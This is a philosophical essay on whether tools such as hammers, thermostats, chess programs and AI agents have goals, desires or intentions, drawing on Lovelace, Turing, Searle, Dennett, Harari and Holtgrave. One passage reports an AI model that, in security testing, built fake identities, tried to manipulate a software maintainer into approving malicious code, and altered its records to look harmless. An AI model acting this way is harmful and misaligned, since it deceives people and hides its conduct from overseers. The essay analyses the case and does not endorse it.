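# Can a tool have intentions, and when does a tool control its user?

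## What are tools, agents and intentions?

People who call a computer a tool mean that, like a hammer, it doesn't want anything, and that the person who uses it or built it is the one who acts. Others reply that some machines now choose their own means to an end, and so decide things for themselves.

The dispute began in philosophy and has since reached engineering, where companies sell programs called "AI agents". Much of it depends on ordinary words that also have technical uses. Two people can agree on every fact about how a machine works and still disagree about whether it decides anything, because one uses "decide" to mean picking an option and the other uses it to mean making up one's mind.

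### A cup of tea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has an example that serves for all of these words: Nora wants tea.

A tool is something that someone uses as a means to their own end. Nora's kettle is a tool because she uses it to boil water for tea. A tool can be made of anything and be as simple as a stone that somebody uses to prop a door open. The definition also allows a tool to be an agent. If Nora rides a horse to the shop for tea, the horse is a means to her end, but it also does a fair amount on its own. So the fact that a computer is a tool does not by itself show that it is not an agent.

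The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Read broadly, this includes a kettle, which acts on water by heating it. Philosophers usually use a narrower definition. On the standard view, given its modern form by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being is an agent only if it can act intentionally. Suppose Nora switches on a kettle and the noise wakes her flatmate, who she thought was out. She switches it on intentionally but wakes him unintentionally. Waking him is still her action, because the same event is intentional under another description, "switching on the kettle". The kettle also wakes him, but on the standard view it performs no action, because nothing it does is intentional under any description.

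Some writers define agency less strictly. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports the philosopher Christian List's definition, on which an intentional agent has states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton treat agency as a bundle of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning, rather than as a single threshold. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to agency, or that a sponge larva does when it swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef. They do deny agency to a grain of sand carried by a current, even if it happens to follow a similar path.

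A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards and adjusts to reach. Nora's goal is a cup of tea, so if the kettle is broken, she heats water in a pan. The kettle has no goal in this sense, because it has no second way to boil water. Its makers gave it the purpose of boiling water, and whether any machine has goals of its own, rather than only ones given to it in this way, is a separate dispute.

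Desire is harder to define. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, feel an urge for it until she does, find the thought of it pleasant, keep returning to that thought, and judge that tea seems a good idea. Theories of desire disagree about which of these effects is essential. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but need not want to. The theory's defenders therefore add belief, so that Nora desires tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her tea. The philosopher Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to this version too. A tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault may, out of nerves, become disposed to serve that way, even though he does not want to double-fault.

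Rival theories define desire differently, and whether a machine can have desires may depend on which theory is right. If desire is a disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure, then something that cannot feel cannot have desires. Galen Strawson, who defends that theory, also holds that desire requires consciousness. Timothy Schroeder holds instead that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. His theory allows that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is likely to seem outlandish at first. Anyone who claims that a computer wants nothing is relying on some theory of desire, even if they don't have one in mind.

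Nora also wants to finish a letter, and she cannot do both at once. When she settles on the tea, she makes a decision. Chai and Railton describe decision-making as the capacity to select and initiate behaviour by comparing expected values or by some other criterion. A program that scores the available moves in a game and plays the highest-scoring one decides in that sense. In a more demanding sense, deciding to do something means coming to intend it, and whether the program decides in this sense depends on whether it can intend.

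An intention is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), it takes three forms, which one example can illustrate. At noon, Nora intends to make tea at four. At four, she fills the kettle with the intention of making tea. She also fills it intentionally, rather than by knocking the tap with her elbow. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a desire and a matching belief. He changed his mind because of cases like Nora's at noon, when she has not yet done anything for the desire and belief to explain. Many philosophers now follow Michael Bratman in treating intention as a distinct state that guides later planning. An intention differs from even the strongest desire because it settles what to do. Nora may want coffee more and still intend to have tea. She can also want the rain to stop,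 but she cannot intend it, because she cannot stop the rain.

A person can also produce a result intentionally without intending it. In one of the entry's cases, a man takes money to pump water into a household's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He does not aim at the poisoning and may not want it. According to the entry, he still poisons the household intentionally, because he foresaw the poisoning and carried on.

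### Intention and intentionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to stand for them. Despite the similar name, this is different from having intentions. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at its object like a bow at a target. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality.

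Nora's belief that there is milk in the fridge has intentionality because it is about the milk, but it doesn't commit her to doing anything. Her hope that the milk is fresh and her fear that it is not are also about the milk. Her intention to make tea is about making tea, so it has intentionality too. Intentions are therefore one of many kinds of state with intentionality, and they differ from the others in the part they play in producing action.

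The adjective "intentional" can describe either a state that is about something or an act done with an intention, so the two are easy to confuse. A belief is about something without aiming to do anything, and so is a map, though a map has only the derived intentionality that people give it. So even if a chess program has internal states that are about the pieces on the board, it does not follow that the program acts with intent. Likewise, even if a computer commits itself to nothing, its internal states may still be about something.

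An intention has to be an intention to do something, so a machine can have intentions only if some of its states are about something. This is why critics of machine minds so often argue about meaning when they want to show that machines have no purposes.

### Predicting a chess program

The word "intentional" also appears in the name of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an idea that recurs throughout the debate. In his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", Dennett asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves and described three strategies, which he called stances. Suppose the opponent has mistakenly left her queen where the program can take it without losing a piece in return.

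From the physical stance, she would predict the machine's behaviour from the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. In principle this works for anything the machine will do, but nobody could finish the calculation in time to make a move. Coyne (2023) observes in *Intentional systems* that people tend to take this stance when something has gone wrong, as when they use physics to explain why wet matches do not light.

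From the design stance, she ignores the circuits and relies on knowing how the program works. Suppose the program looks a few moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces left on each side, and plays the move with the best total. A queen is worth nine points, so she predicts that the program will take the queen. The prediction is good as long as the machine runs as designed.

From the intentional stance, she doesn't need to know anything about circuits or code. She treats the program as a rational player and works out what such a player ought to believe (where the pieces stand, how they move) and want (to win). Then she predicts the move that would serve those wants given those beliefs, which is again to take the queen. This shortcut can give wrong predictions. If a programmer has mistyped the queen's value as zero, the program may leave the queen alone, and only someone who reads the code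 would predict that. If a chip overheats and the machine freezes, even reading the code wouldn't have helped her predict it.

A system passes Dennett's test for what he called an intentional system if the third strategy, treating it as though it had beliefs and desires, allows useful predictions. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, good chess computers pass, and whether they "really" have beliefs and desires is beside the point. The "intentional" in the name comes from intentionality, since the stance deals with beliefs and desires generally, so calling a chess program an intentional system doesn't imply that it has committed itself to anything. Philosophers disagree about whether passing the test is enough for agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, most defenders of the standard view think an agent must also have the right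 internal states.

### The thermostat

A much simpler machine raises the same difficulty. A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by feedback control, which takes four things: a set value, a measurement, an error and a correction. Somebody sets the dial to 65 degrees Fahrenheit. A strip of two bonded metals bends as the room warms or cools, and this bending is the measurement. The error is the gap between the two:

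error = set value − measured value

When the error grows large enough, the strip closes a switch and the heater comes on. If the room is 62 degrees, for example, the error is 3 and the heater runs. The room warms, the error shrinks, and a little above 65 the strip bends back and opens the switch. Then the room cools and the cycle starts again.

The arrangement is a loop because the result of each correction feeds into the next measurement. This is also why the device can cope with events its designer never listed. The heater runs longer if someone opens a window and less if twenty guests arrive, although the thermostat detects neither windows nor guests. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it runs from six to eight whether the room is freezing or stifling.

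Dennett allowed that one can take the intentional stance even toward a thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an example of such an explanation: at noon the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. This description fits, but it predicts nothing that the four-part account doesn't, and it raises silly questions, such as whether the thermostat might be tired of the job by evening.

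### Language models and AI agents

The machines central to the present argument are harder to describe in either way. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text. A program compares the network's guess at the next piece of a passage with the actual next piece, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. Further training then usually teaches the model to follow instructions. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, as a programmer might write down that a queen is worth nine points. Chai and Railton stress that general-purpose learning algorithms and large amounts of data now do what pre-programmed rules once did. On its own, a model only turns one text into another. It becomes what the industry calls an AI agent when engineers run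 it in a loop with access to tools, so that its output can trigger a web search, run code or send a message, and the result becomes input for the next step. Asked to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening, such a system might check the schedules, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before, and pay, without instructions for any of these steps.

The ticket remains the user's goal. Chai and Railton note that people still mostly set the end goals of these systems, while the systems have latitude over sub-goals and plans. The two sides dispute whether that latitude amounts to agency, and calling the systems "agents" does not settle the question. Fourie describes a range of positions. At the permissive end, Luciano Floridi and others judge agency by how interactive, autonomous and adaptable a system's behaviour is. At the other end, some theorists ground agency in the organisation of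 living things, which maintain themselves and have norms that arise from their own conditions of existence. Barandiaran and Almendros apply that standard and conclude that current language models are not agents.

Fourie also recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. During cyber-security testing, the model researched the human maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and attempted to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The word "attempted" already implies that the model had an aim. Some readers will take the word literally, but a reader who thinks of the model as a tool can accept the whole account as a convenient summary of its outputs and deny that anyone but the people involved attempted anything.

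Can a machine want or decide anything, in a stronger sense than the one that is useful to someone playing chess against it? Can a tool control the person who uses it? A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and an engineer can explain how without supposing that it wants anything. Whether a tool could control a person in this way depends partly on what "control" means.

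## How far is a computer like a hammer?

Noam Chomsky reportedly said that technology is like a hammer, which "doesn't care" whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the remark as an example of a view that people often take to be obvious. People also make the comparison in everyday talk about AI, and Axbom wrote *If a hammer was like AI* (2023) in reply to those who say, "It's really no different from a hammer."

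People seldom spell the comparison out, but as an argument it runs roughly like this:

1. A hammer wants nothing and decides nothing, so whatever a person does with a hammer is that person's own doing.
2. A computer is a tool, like a hammer.
3. So a computer wants nothing and decides nothing, and whatever it does is the doing of the person who uses it or built it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a tool can also be an agent, as Nora's horse is. The argument needs a stronger second premise, that a computer shares whatever features explain why a hammer wants nothing.

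### Four features of a hammer

Suppose Nora is hanging a picture. Her hammer doesn't start working until she picks it up. Nothing inside it adjusts to its surroundings, such as whether the wall is brick or plaster. It doesn't respond to results either. If the nail bends, the next blow lands in the same place unless Nora moves her hand. Nora chooses both the end, a picture on the wall, and the means, a nail and a few blows in a particular spot.

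The thermostat, the chess program and the kind of AI agent that buys cinema tickets differ in how many of these features they share:

| Feature | Hammer | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing without a hand | True | False: it turns the heater on in an empty house | Partly true: it waits for its opponent, but finds its own reply | False: after one instruction it can take many steps unattended |
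| It has no inner states that vary with its surroundings | True, for practical purposes | False: the metal strip bends with the temperature | False: its memory tracks the position on the board | False: it keeps a running text of what it has found |
| It does not respond to results | True | False: the heat makes the strip bend back and open the switch | False: it recalculates after each exchange of moves | False: if a website fails to load, it can try another |
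| Its user picks both the end and the means | True | Partly true: the user picks the temperature, but the designer picked the means | False: the programmer fixed the end, and the program picks the moves | Partly true: the user picks the end, but the system picks most of the means |

The machines differ most in how many means they can choose from. A thermostat has only one, the heater. A chess program chooses among dozens of legal moves, and its programmer may not know in advance which one it will play, but it can only play chess. An AI agent asked to get a ticket has a much wider choice. The user did not choose the steps it took, so it is harder to say that each of them was the user's own doing.

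None of this proves that any of the machines wants anything. A thermostat lacks three of the four features, and few people believe that it wants a warm room. When a machine lacks one of the features, the defender of the tool view loses one reason for thinking that it wants nothing, but it may still want nothing. Similarly, it is a mistake to argue that mushrooms can't walk because they are plants, but they still can't walk. The defender can give other reasons for thinking that an AI agent wants nothing, for example that wanting requires feeling, or that the agent's only goals are ones its designers gave it.

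Some computer scientists reject the hammer comparison without concluding that machines are agents like us. In *Between Hammer and Terminator*, Sileno and Zurek (2023) hold that people are always ultimately responsible. But they distinguish three abilities that a machine can have to some extent: controlling its actions, foreseeing their outcomes, and evaluating those outcomes against some standard. They see no obstacle in principle to the first two, and think the third is the hardest to build. The robot assassin of the *Terminator* films has better control and foresight than a person, but almost no moral limits on what it does. They worry that engineers who think of such a machine as a mere hammer would have no methods for repairing its standard of evaluation, because hammers don't have one.

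### Lovelace and Turing on originality

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known early version of the tool view in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not finished building. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

Lovelace thought the engine was more complex than a hammer. She explained that it could change course partway through a calculation. In her worked example, which computes a sequence of fractions called the Bernoulli numbers, it would do one thing if a certain step gave zero and another if the step gave more than zero. She also pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever solved, as long as people knew the series of operations and supplied it.

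The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He thought a better objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, but machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. But he wrote that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He thought the claim that machines cannot surprise us rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind which knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

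Turing's remark that machines often surprise him is a good reply to people who say that machines never surprise anyone, but Lovelace hadn't said that. The engine she described could have surprised its users with the answer to a sum. Surprising people also doesn't show that a machine has intentions, since dice surprise people and have none.

Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. He noted that this definition doesn't assume the machine feels anything. He wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to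 order it to do. Language models fit his description well, since nobody writes their rules by hand.

A follower of Lovelace could answer that people still wrote the rules by which the machine learns. Turing agreed that those rules stay the same throughout. Learning changes only more modest rules, which hold for a time. He compared this to the United States Constitution, presumably because ordinary laws change under it. So people supplied the method of learning, but the machine arrived at its later methods by learning.

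If Lovelace meant that people must know the steps a machine takes, learning machines are an exception to her claim. But that doesn't show that they have purposes. A baker may not know what happens inside a sourdough starter, and that is no reason to think the starter wants anything.

Turing also compared the machine in Lovelace's objection to a piano string. Someone puts in an idea, and the machine responds and then falls silent, like a string struck by a hammer. He suggested that some human minds are more like a nuclear pile above its critical size, where one neutron sets off a growing chain of others, and he asked whether a machine could be like that too. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument. An AI agent running in its loop can go on for longer than a piano string, but its many steps may still serve the single purpose its user started with.

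### Harari's knife

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the view that AI is a tool. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or murder someone. He called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" which to do (*Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs*, The Christian Post, 2026). He added that AI can invent new kinds of knives, and that it can lie and manipulate (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, World Economic Forum, 2026).

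Harari also compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to a king in a story about early Britain, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. He said leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries because they know a mercenary has a mind of his own, but they don't accept that AI systems can think.

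The mercenaries were the king's tools as well as agents, and Harari's case for grouping AI with them depends on his claim that "if they can think, they are agents". He says that AI can already think better than many people if thinking means putting words in order, but he leaves open whether it means only that. He also says there is so far "zero evidence" that AI systems feel anything. On theories that tie desire to pleasure and displeasure, then, Harari's knife might choose to commit murder rather than cut salad without wanting to do either.

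The knife is also less like an ordinary AI agent than it seems, because it chooses its own goal. A closer comparison would be a knife that decides what to cut after its owner tells it to make lunch. That knife could still choose a harmful way to carry out its task, as Mythos 5 did in its security test.

### Two recent defences of the tool view

Margaryan (2025) wrote *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, in response to an earlier version of Harari's claim, which he made on *The Daily Show*. She thinks that calling AI a competitor, as he does, transfers agency from people to machines, or really to the people who design and control the machines. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because she thinks collaboration requires partners of similar status. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intentionality, and can regulate and reflect on its own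 conduct. She says machines currently can't do these things, so she considers AI an advanced tool.

Her list of requirements is demanding, and she gives no way to check whether a given system meets them. An AI agent that draws up a plan before it buys a ticket has something like forethought, so she needs to explain why this doesn't count. She spends much of the essay arguing that AI should be a tool that stays firmly under human control and serves human purposes. One can agree with that and still think that some AI systems are agents, just as one can think that a rider should control a horse without denying that the horse is an agent.

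In *An Agent or a Tool?* (*Contemporary Aesthetics*, 2025), Holtgrave accepts that we can describe AI as an agent of some kind. He asks whether we should, when a person is also involved and that person's agency explains what happened at least as well. He says that if he burns his hair because he doesn't know how to use a toaster, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation.

His main example is a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. At first the robot draws single lines well but makes a mess of whole paintings. The painter learns to give it more detailed commands, and in time she knows what to expect from it and how to get the picture she intends. A bystander watching the robot work thinks that it made the painting. The painter sees it as another device she has mastered, like a brush. Holtgrave sides with the painter, arguing that people see an agent in a machine when they don't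 know how to handle it. If the bystander knew the robot as well as she does, he says, the bystander would blame any flaw in the picture on the way she used it.

Holtgrave considers several objections. One is that AI systems are too opaque for anyone to master in this way. He replies that a photographer can learn what a camera will do without knowing the physics inside it. He adds that researchers may find out how to explain AI systems, though he admits this is speculative. Another objection is that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input. He answers that dice do too, and that a person who throws them can intend to leave the result to chance, as Dadaist artists did.

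He also uses the philosopher Martin Heidegger's work to address the objection that a hammer, unlike an AI system, has nothing complicated going on inside it. On Heidegger's account, a hammer is a tool because of its place among other things that people use, not because of its weight and shape. Hammers are for driving nails, nails for joining boards, and boards for making walls. In the same way, AI is a tool in a hospital if doctors use it for diagnosis and use the diagnosis to choose a treatment, whatever goes on inside it.

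This is a good argument that AI systems can be tools, but it leaves open whether they are also agents. The painter example is meant to settle that question, but I don't think it can, because an agent can be predictable. A conductor who has worked with an orchestra for years knows what to expect from the players and how to get the sound she wants, but the players are still agents.

Holtgrave says that a human labourer on a building site can be both a tool and an agent. If the building fails, he says, it is implausible to blame only the employer's lack of practical knowledge. But when an AI system departs from what its user intended, he thinks talk of its agency only reflects the user's ignorance. This seems to assume the difference between people and machines that he needs to establish.

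### Guns, speed bumps and neutrality

People who compare computers to hammers often add that tools are neutral. The American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", is the best-known example. The slogan can mean that a gun has no intentions, or that a gun makes no difference to what people do. A gun can lack intentions and still make a difference to what people do.

Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) gives one of the few explicit philosophical defences of neutrality. In Heyndels's reconstruction, Pitt argues that an artefact can have moral values in it only if people can identify those values by observation, and that people can't do this. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Heyndels agrees with an earlier critic that this risks settling the matter by definition, because no object can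 endorse anything.

Heyndels replies that a value is what people endorse, such as fairness, and not the endorsement itself. He also argues that nobody can properly describe an artefact in purely physical terms. A list of the shapes and materials of a city bench with spikes on it, for example, leaves out that the spikes are meant to keep homeless people away. He argues that if observers can identify what an artefact is for, they can also identify values in it. This makes it harder to call the bench neutral, but the spikes have no intentions of their own, and their purpose came from the people who put them there.

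Bruno Latour (1999), in *Pandora's Hope*, gives a different argument against the slogan. As *A Feel for Things* summarises his account, neither the gun nor the person does the killing, and the agency emerges from the two together. Latour applies this idea to action in general. When a chimpanzee uses a sharp stick to get a banana, he says, the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. He even thinks the headline "Woman goes into space" is unfair, because people fly only in combination with launch pads, engines and much else.

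Latour is right that the tool belongs in the explanation. An angry man with a gun can do things he couldn't do with his fists, and may form plans he wouldn't have formed without it. But a combination can have a property that one of its parts lacks. Latour allows that one participant may be the prime mover, so his view is compatible with saying that only the man intended to kill.

A tool can shape an action without intending anything. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are much more biased towards killing than pillows, although people have killed with pillows too. Axbom gives the example of a touchless soap dispenser that doesn't react to dark skin. It works better for some people than others because of how its manufacturer built it, though the manufacturer need not have intended that result.

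Latour's example of a speed bump on a university campus shows how a tool can change what people do, and even why they do it, without having any commitment to the result. Drivers who obey a sign slow down to avoid endangering students, while drivers who reach a speed bump slow down for the more selfish reason of protecting their car's suspension. The chancellor wants slower traffic and doesn't mind which reason works. If drivers started going round the bump over the grass, only she would try to slow them down again, by calling the engineers back.

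An AI agent, like the chancellor, may try another method when its first one fails. That makes it less like a speed bump, but doesn't show whether the goal it keeps pursuing is its own.

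## Are a machine's goals only borrowed from people?

Nora's AI agent looks for a cinema ticket because she wants to see a film. If she had wanted a haircut, it would have looked for a hairdresser. People who call the agent a tool often conclude that the goal is hers alone, and that the agent has a goal only in the way a shopping list does. Philosophers have long made a similar claim about meaning.

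### A road sign and a belief

A triangular road sign with a deer on it warns of deer only because a road authority put it up as a warning and drivers know how to read it. If everyone forgot the convention, the sign would be only painted metal. It has derived intentionality, meaning that it is about deer only because people use it that way.

Nora sees the sign and comes to believe that deer are nearby. Her belief is also about deer, but no one has to decide what it stands for. Philosophers who think beliefs don't borrow their meaning from anything say that beliefs have original (or intrinsic) intentionality.

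John Searle, an American philosopher, built much of his case against machine minds on this distinction. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he held that the meaning of words rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. He thought that computers, like words, get their intentionality from minds. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a chess computer that "wants" to take a bishop. The computer has at most derived intentionality, which depends on the intentionality of its programmers. Searle's opponents are functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by its role in a system, not by what the system is made of. They believe a computer would have original intentionality just by running a sophisticated enough program.

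Searle's best-known argument against them, the Chinese Room, is about whether following a program could amount to understanding. A later argument is about interpretation, and Preston notes that it concedes even less to the machine. It goes roughly like this:

1. To compute is to handle symbols according to their form.
2. Nothing in physics makes a thing a symbol. Somebody has to treat it as one.
3. So a machine computes only relative to somebody who treats its states as symbols.
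4. A mental state has its content whatever anyone makes of it.
5. So computing can't be enough to give a machine mental states.

Searle applied this even to sums. As COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* explains, he accepted that a computer can take 2 and 2 and put out 4, but thought that the output means nothing until a person interprets it. The chip contains only voltages. One person could read a pattern of voltages as the number 4 and another as a shade of blue, and nothing in the physics makes either reading correct.

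The second step is true of the labels, but people have less freedom to interpret a machine than it suggests. Whichever numbers Nora adds on a calculator, the display shows their sum. She could treat a brick as a calculator, but she would have to do the sums herself, so the difference between the two doesn't depend on her. Searle could answer that the difference lies in the wiring and has nothing to do with numbers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness and Language*, he held that a causal explanation must cite real features of the world, and that information isn't one because it exists only relative to an observer. On this view, a bending metal strip turns on the heater, and "information about the temperature" is just our way of describing the strip.

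But one could say the same of Nora. Her neurons fire and her foot presses the brake, and "a belief about deer" might just be our way of describing the neurons. Searle rejected this because he thought brains produce meaning as a real biological feature, much as stomachs digest food. He left it to brain science to explain how. Without that explanation, it is hard to say why a machine couldn't produce meaning too.

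Searle also used his view to reassure people. In 2014, he told readers not to fear "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us," according to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A reply to him in The New York Review of Books agreed that digital systems can't think or know anything, but said that the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. Even if Searle is right that computers will never intend to destroy anyone, they might still destroy people without intending to, as a landmine can.

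### Sub-goals and football

*Do AI agents have minds?*, a November 2026 essay in The Conversation that Information Age republished, moves from meaning to goals. It argues as follows:

1. Every mental state is about something. (This is Brentano's view.)
2. To perceive or think is to try to pick out some part of the world, so a mental state is a task that someone performs to reach a goal.
3. So a system has mental states only if it has goals of its own.
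4. A device can serve a goal without having it. A thermostat keeps a room warm without aiming to, and the words in a book refer to things although the book isn't trying to refer to anything.
5. AI agents come up with sub-goals, sometimes complex and unexpected ones, but these mean nothing apart from the aims that people set.
6. Only living things originate goals, because their goals grow out of the work of keeping themselves alive.
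7. So AI agents have no mental states, and therefore no conscious ones.

The second step is doubtful. Nora may lie awake worrying about the rent. Her worry is about something, but she isn't trying to do anything by having it and would be glad to be rid of it. According to the essay, even seeing, which feels passive, becomes a task when we use what we see to find our way around. That may be true of seeing, but it isn't true of every mental state.

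The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which the essay supports with an example from football. A player may have the sub-goal of running past a defender, but that makes no sense without the larger goal of scoring, and scoring makes no sense without the goal of playing football. This shows that sub-goals depend on larger goals, but not that the player must have come up with the larger goals herself. She can be trying to get past the defender even if she didn't invent football, her father signed her up for the team, and her coach told her to run at that particular defender.

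Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, makes a similar claim from computer science. He says that an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative it could have chosen, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems have only "intentions" that people set from outside. He also explains how the word "autonomous" came to mislead people. In politics it meant self-government, but engineers used it for machines that were more flexible than a conveyor belt in how they did a job, though people still had to set the goals and rules. The ticket agent is autonomous in this sense, because it chooses which websites to use for an errand that a person gave it.

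The makers of AI systems adjust them when they don't work as intended, and Rehak takes this as further evidence that the systems are tools. But teachers correct pupils too, and nobody infers that pupils have no goals. Rehak also says that AI systems have no internal representation at all. Yet a chess program's memory tracks every piece on the board, which seems to count as representation unless the word applies only to things with original intentionality. If he uses the word that way, he is assuming what Searle tried to prove.

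Some scientists agree that today's machines mostly lack goals of their own, but don't think this has to be permanent. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) describes a book by Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, who think human minds and language models rest on some of the same principles. They write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", and that the systems' goals belong "largely" to the designers who choose the training data and the rewards. Human brains have systems that let a goal shape planning and reasoning, sometimes for a decade or more. Suri thinks engineers could one day build something like this into a machine. If he is right, today's machines lack a certain kind of mechanism, and a machine might not have to be alive to have it.

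### Where a goal came from and whose it is

The essay and Rehak both argue that because people gave the system its goal, the goal isn't the system's own. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose Nora's mother made her take piano lessons at six, and at first Nora practised only to avoid a scolding. At thirty, years after her mother's death, she plays every evening and turns down invitations so that she can play. Her goal came from her mother, but it is now her own.

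People also get most of their goals from elsewhere. They pick up religions, careers and football teams from the people around them, and they inherit hunger. If a goal had to start with the person who has it, hardly anyone would have any goals.

For generations, farmers bred from the dogs that herded best because they wanted help with their sheep. A young collie that has never seen a sheep may try to round up children. Its urge to herd exists because it suited the farmers, yet few people would say the farmers want to round up the children. Engineers likewise design a machine for their own benefit, whereas parents only influence a child, but that difference may not make the machine's goals merely borrowed.

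A machine can also have a goal that nobody gave it. The chess program with the mistyped queen value will throw its own queen away, although nobody intended that, but this is no reason to say the program dislikes queens. So whether a goal came from outside a system doesn't determine whether it is the system's own.

A better reason to think that the thermostat's goal isn't its own is that its standard of success depends on what people want. Suppose the metal strip corrodes and the room settles at 50 degrees instead of 65. We call this a fault because somebody wanted 65. If the family had moved out and nobody cared about the temperature any more, it would be hard to say what was wrong with 50. But when Nora plays a wrong note alone in her flat, she has failed at something she was trying to do, and nobody else has to supply the standard. We therefore need an account of where standards of success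 and failure come from, and whether a machine could have one that people don't supply.

### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett tested this with a soft-drink machine. It has a device for accepting American quarters, which he called a "two-bitser". A quarter puts the device into a certain state, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc, or slug, puts it into the same state. We call this a mistake, but physics alone doesn't make it one, because the device responds to the slug's weight and size just as it does to a quarter's. It is a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector only because its makers and owners want quarters.

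Now somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. The American mints struck some of these coins on the same metal blanks as quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't distinguish them. When someone puts in a quarter-balboa, the machine goes into the same physical state as before. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is correct, and the mistake is to accept an American quarter.

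Dennett asked what Q means the first time the machine accepts a Panamanian coin. He answered that it depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it gets its first coin right. If it arrived by accident, Q means nothing until someone decides to use the machine. Nobody could settle the matter by opening the machine up, even if they found, as Dennett imagined, a counter still showing its total of more than a million coins from its years in America.

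Searle could accept all of this, since it is a clear case of derived intentionality. When Dennett raised the example with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Fodor told him it was irrelevant for that reason. Dennett disagreed with both of them about people. He imagined sending a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses", animals that look just like horses but aren't. Jones sees one and thinks what he would normally think on seeing a horse. The question is whether he has mistaken it for a horse or correctly recognised a schmorse. Searle and Fodor held that there must be a fact about what Jones really means, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about Jones than about the coin machine, and that people are much more sophisticated devices of the same general kind.

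### The robot that must last until 2401

Dennett didn't expect the coin machine to persuade anyone who disagreed, so he added a second story. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You need something to protect the capsule and supply it with energy. You could build a fixed installation, rooted in place like a plant, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. So you build a giant robot that can move around like an animal, and put the capsule inside.

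You will be asleep, so you can't steer. The robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans. It may also have to compete or cooperate with robots that other people have built, and it may take on projects that last a century. Dennett pointed out that another robot might talk it into giving up its mission and sacrificing itself, with you inside.

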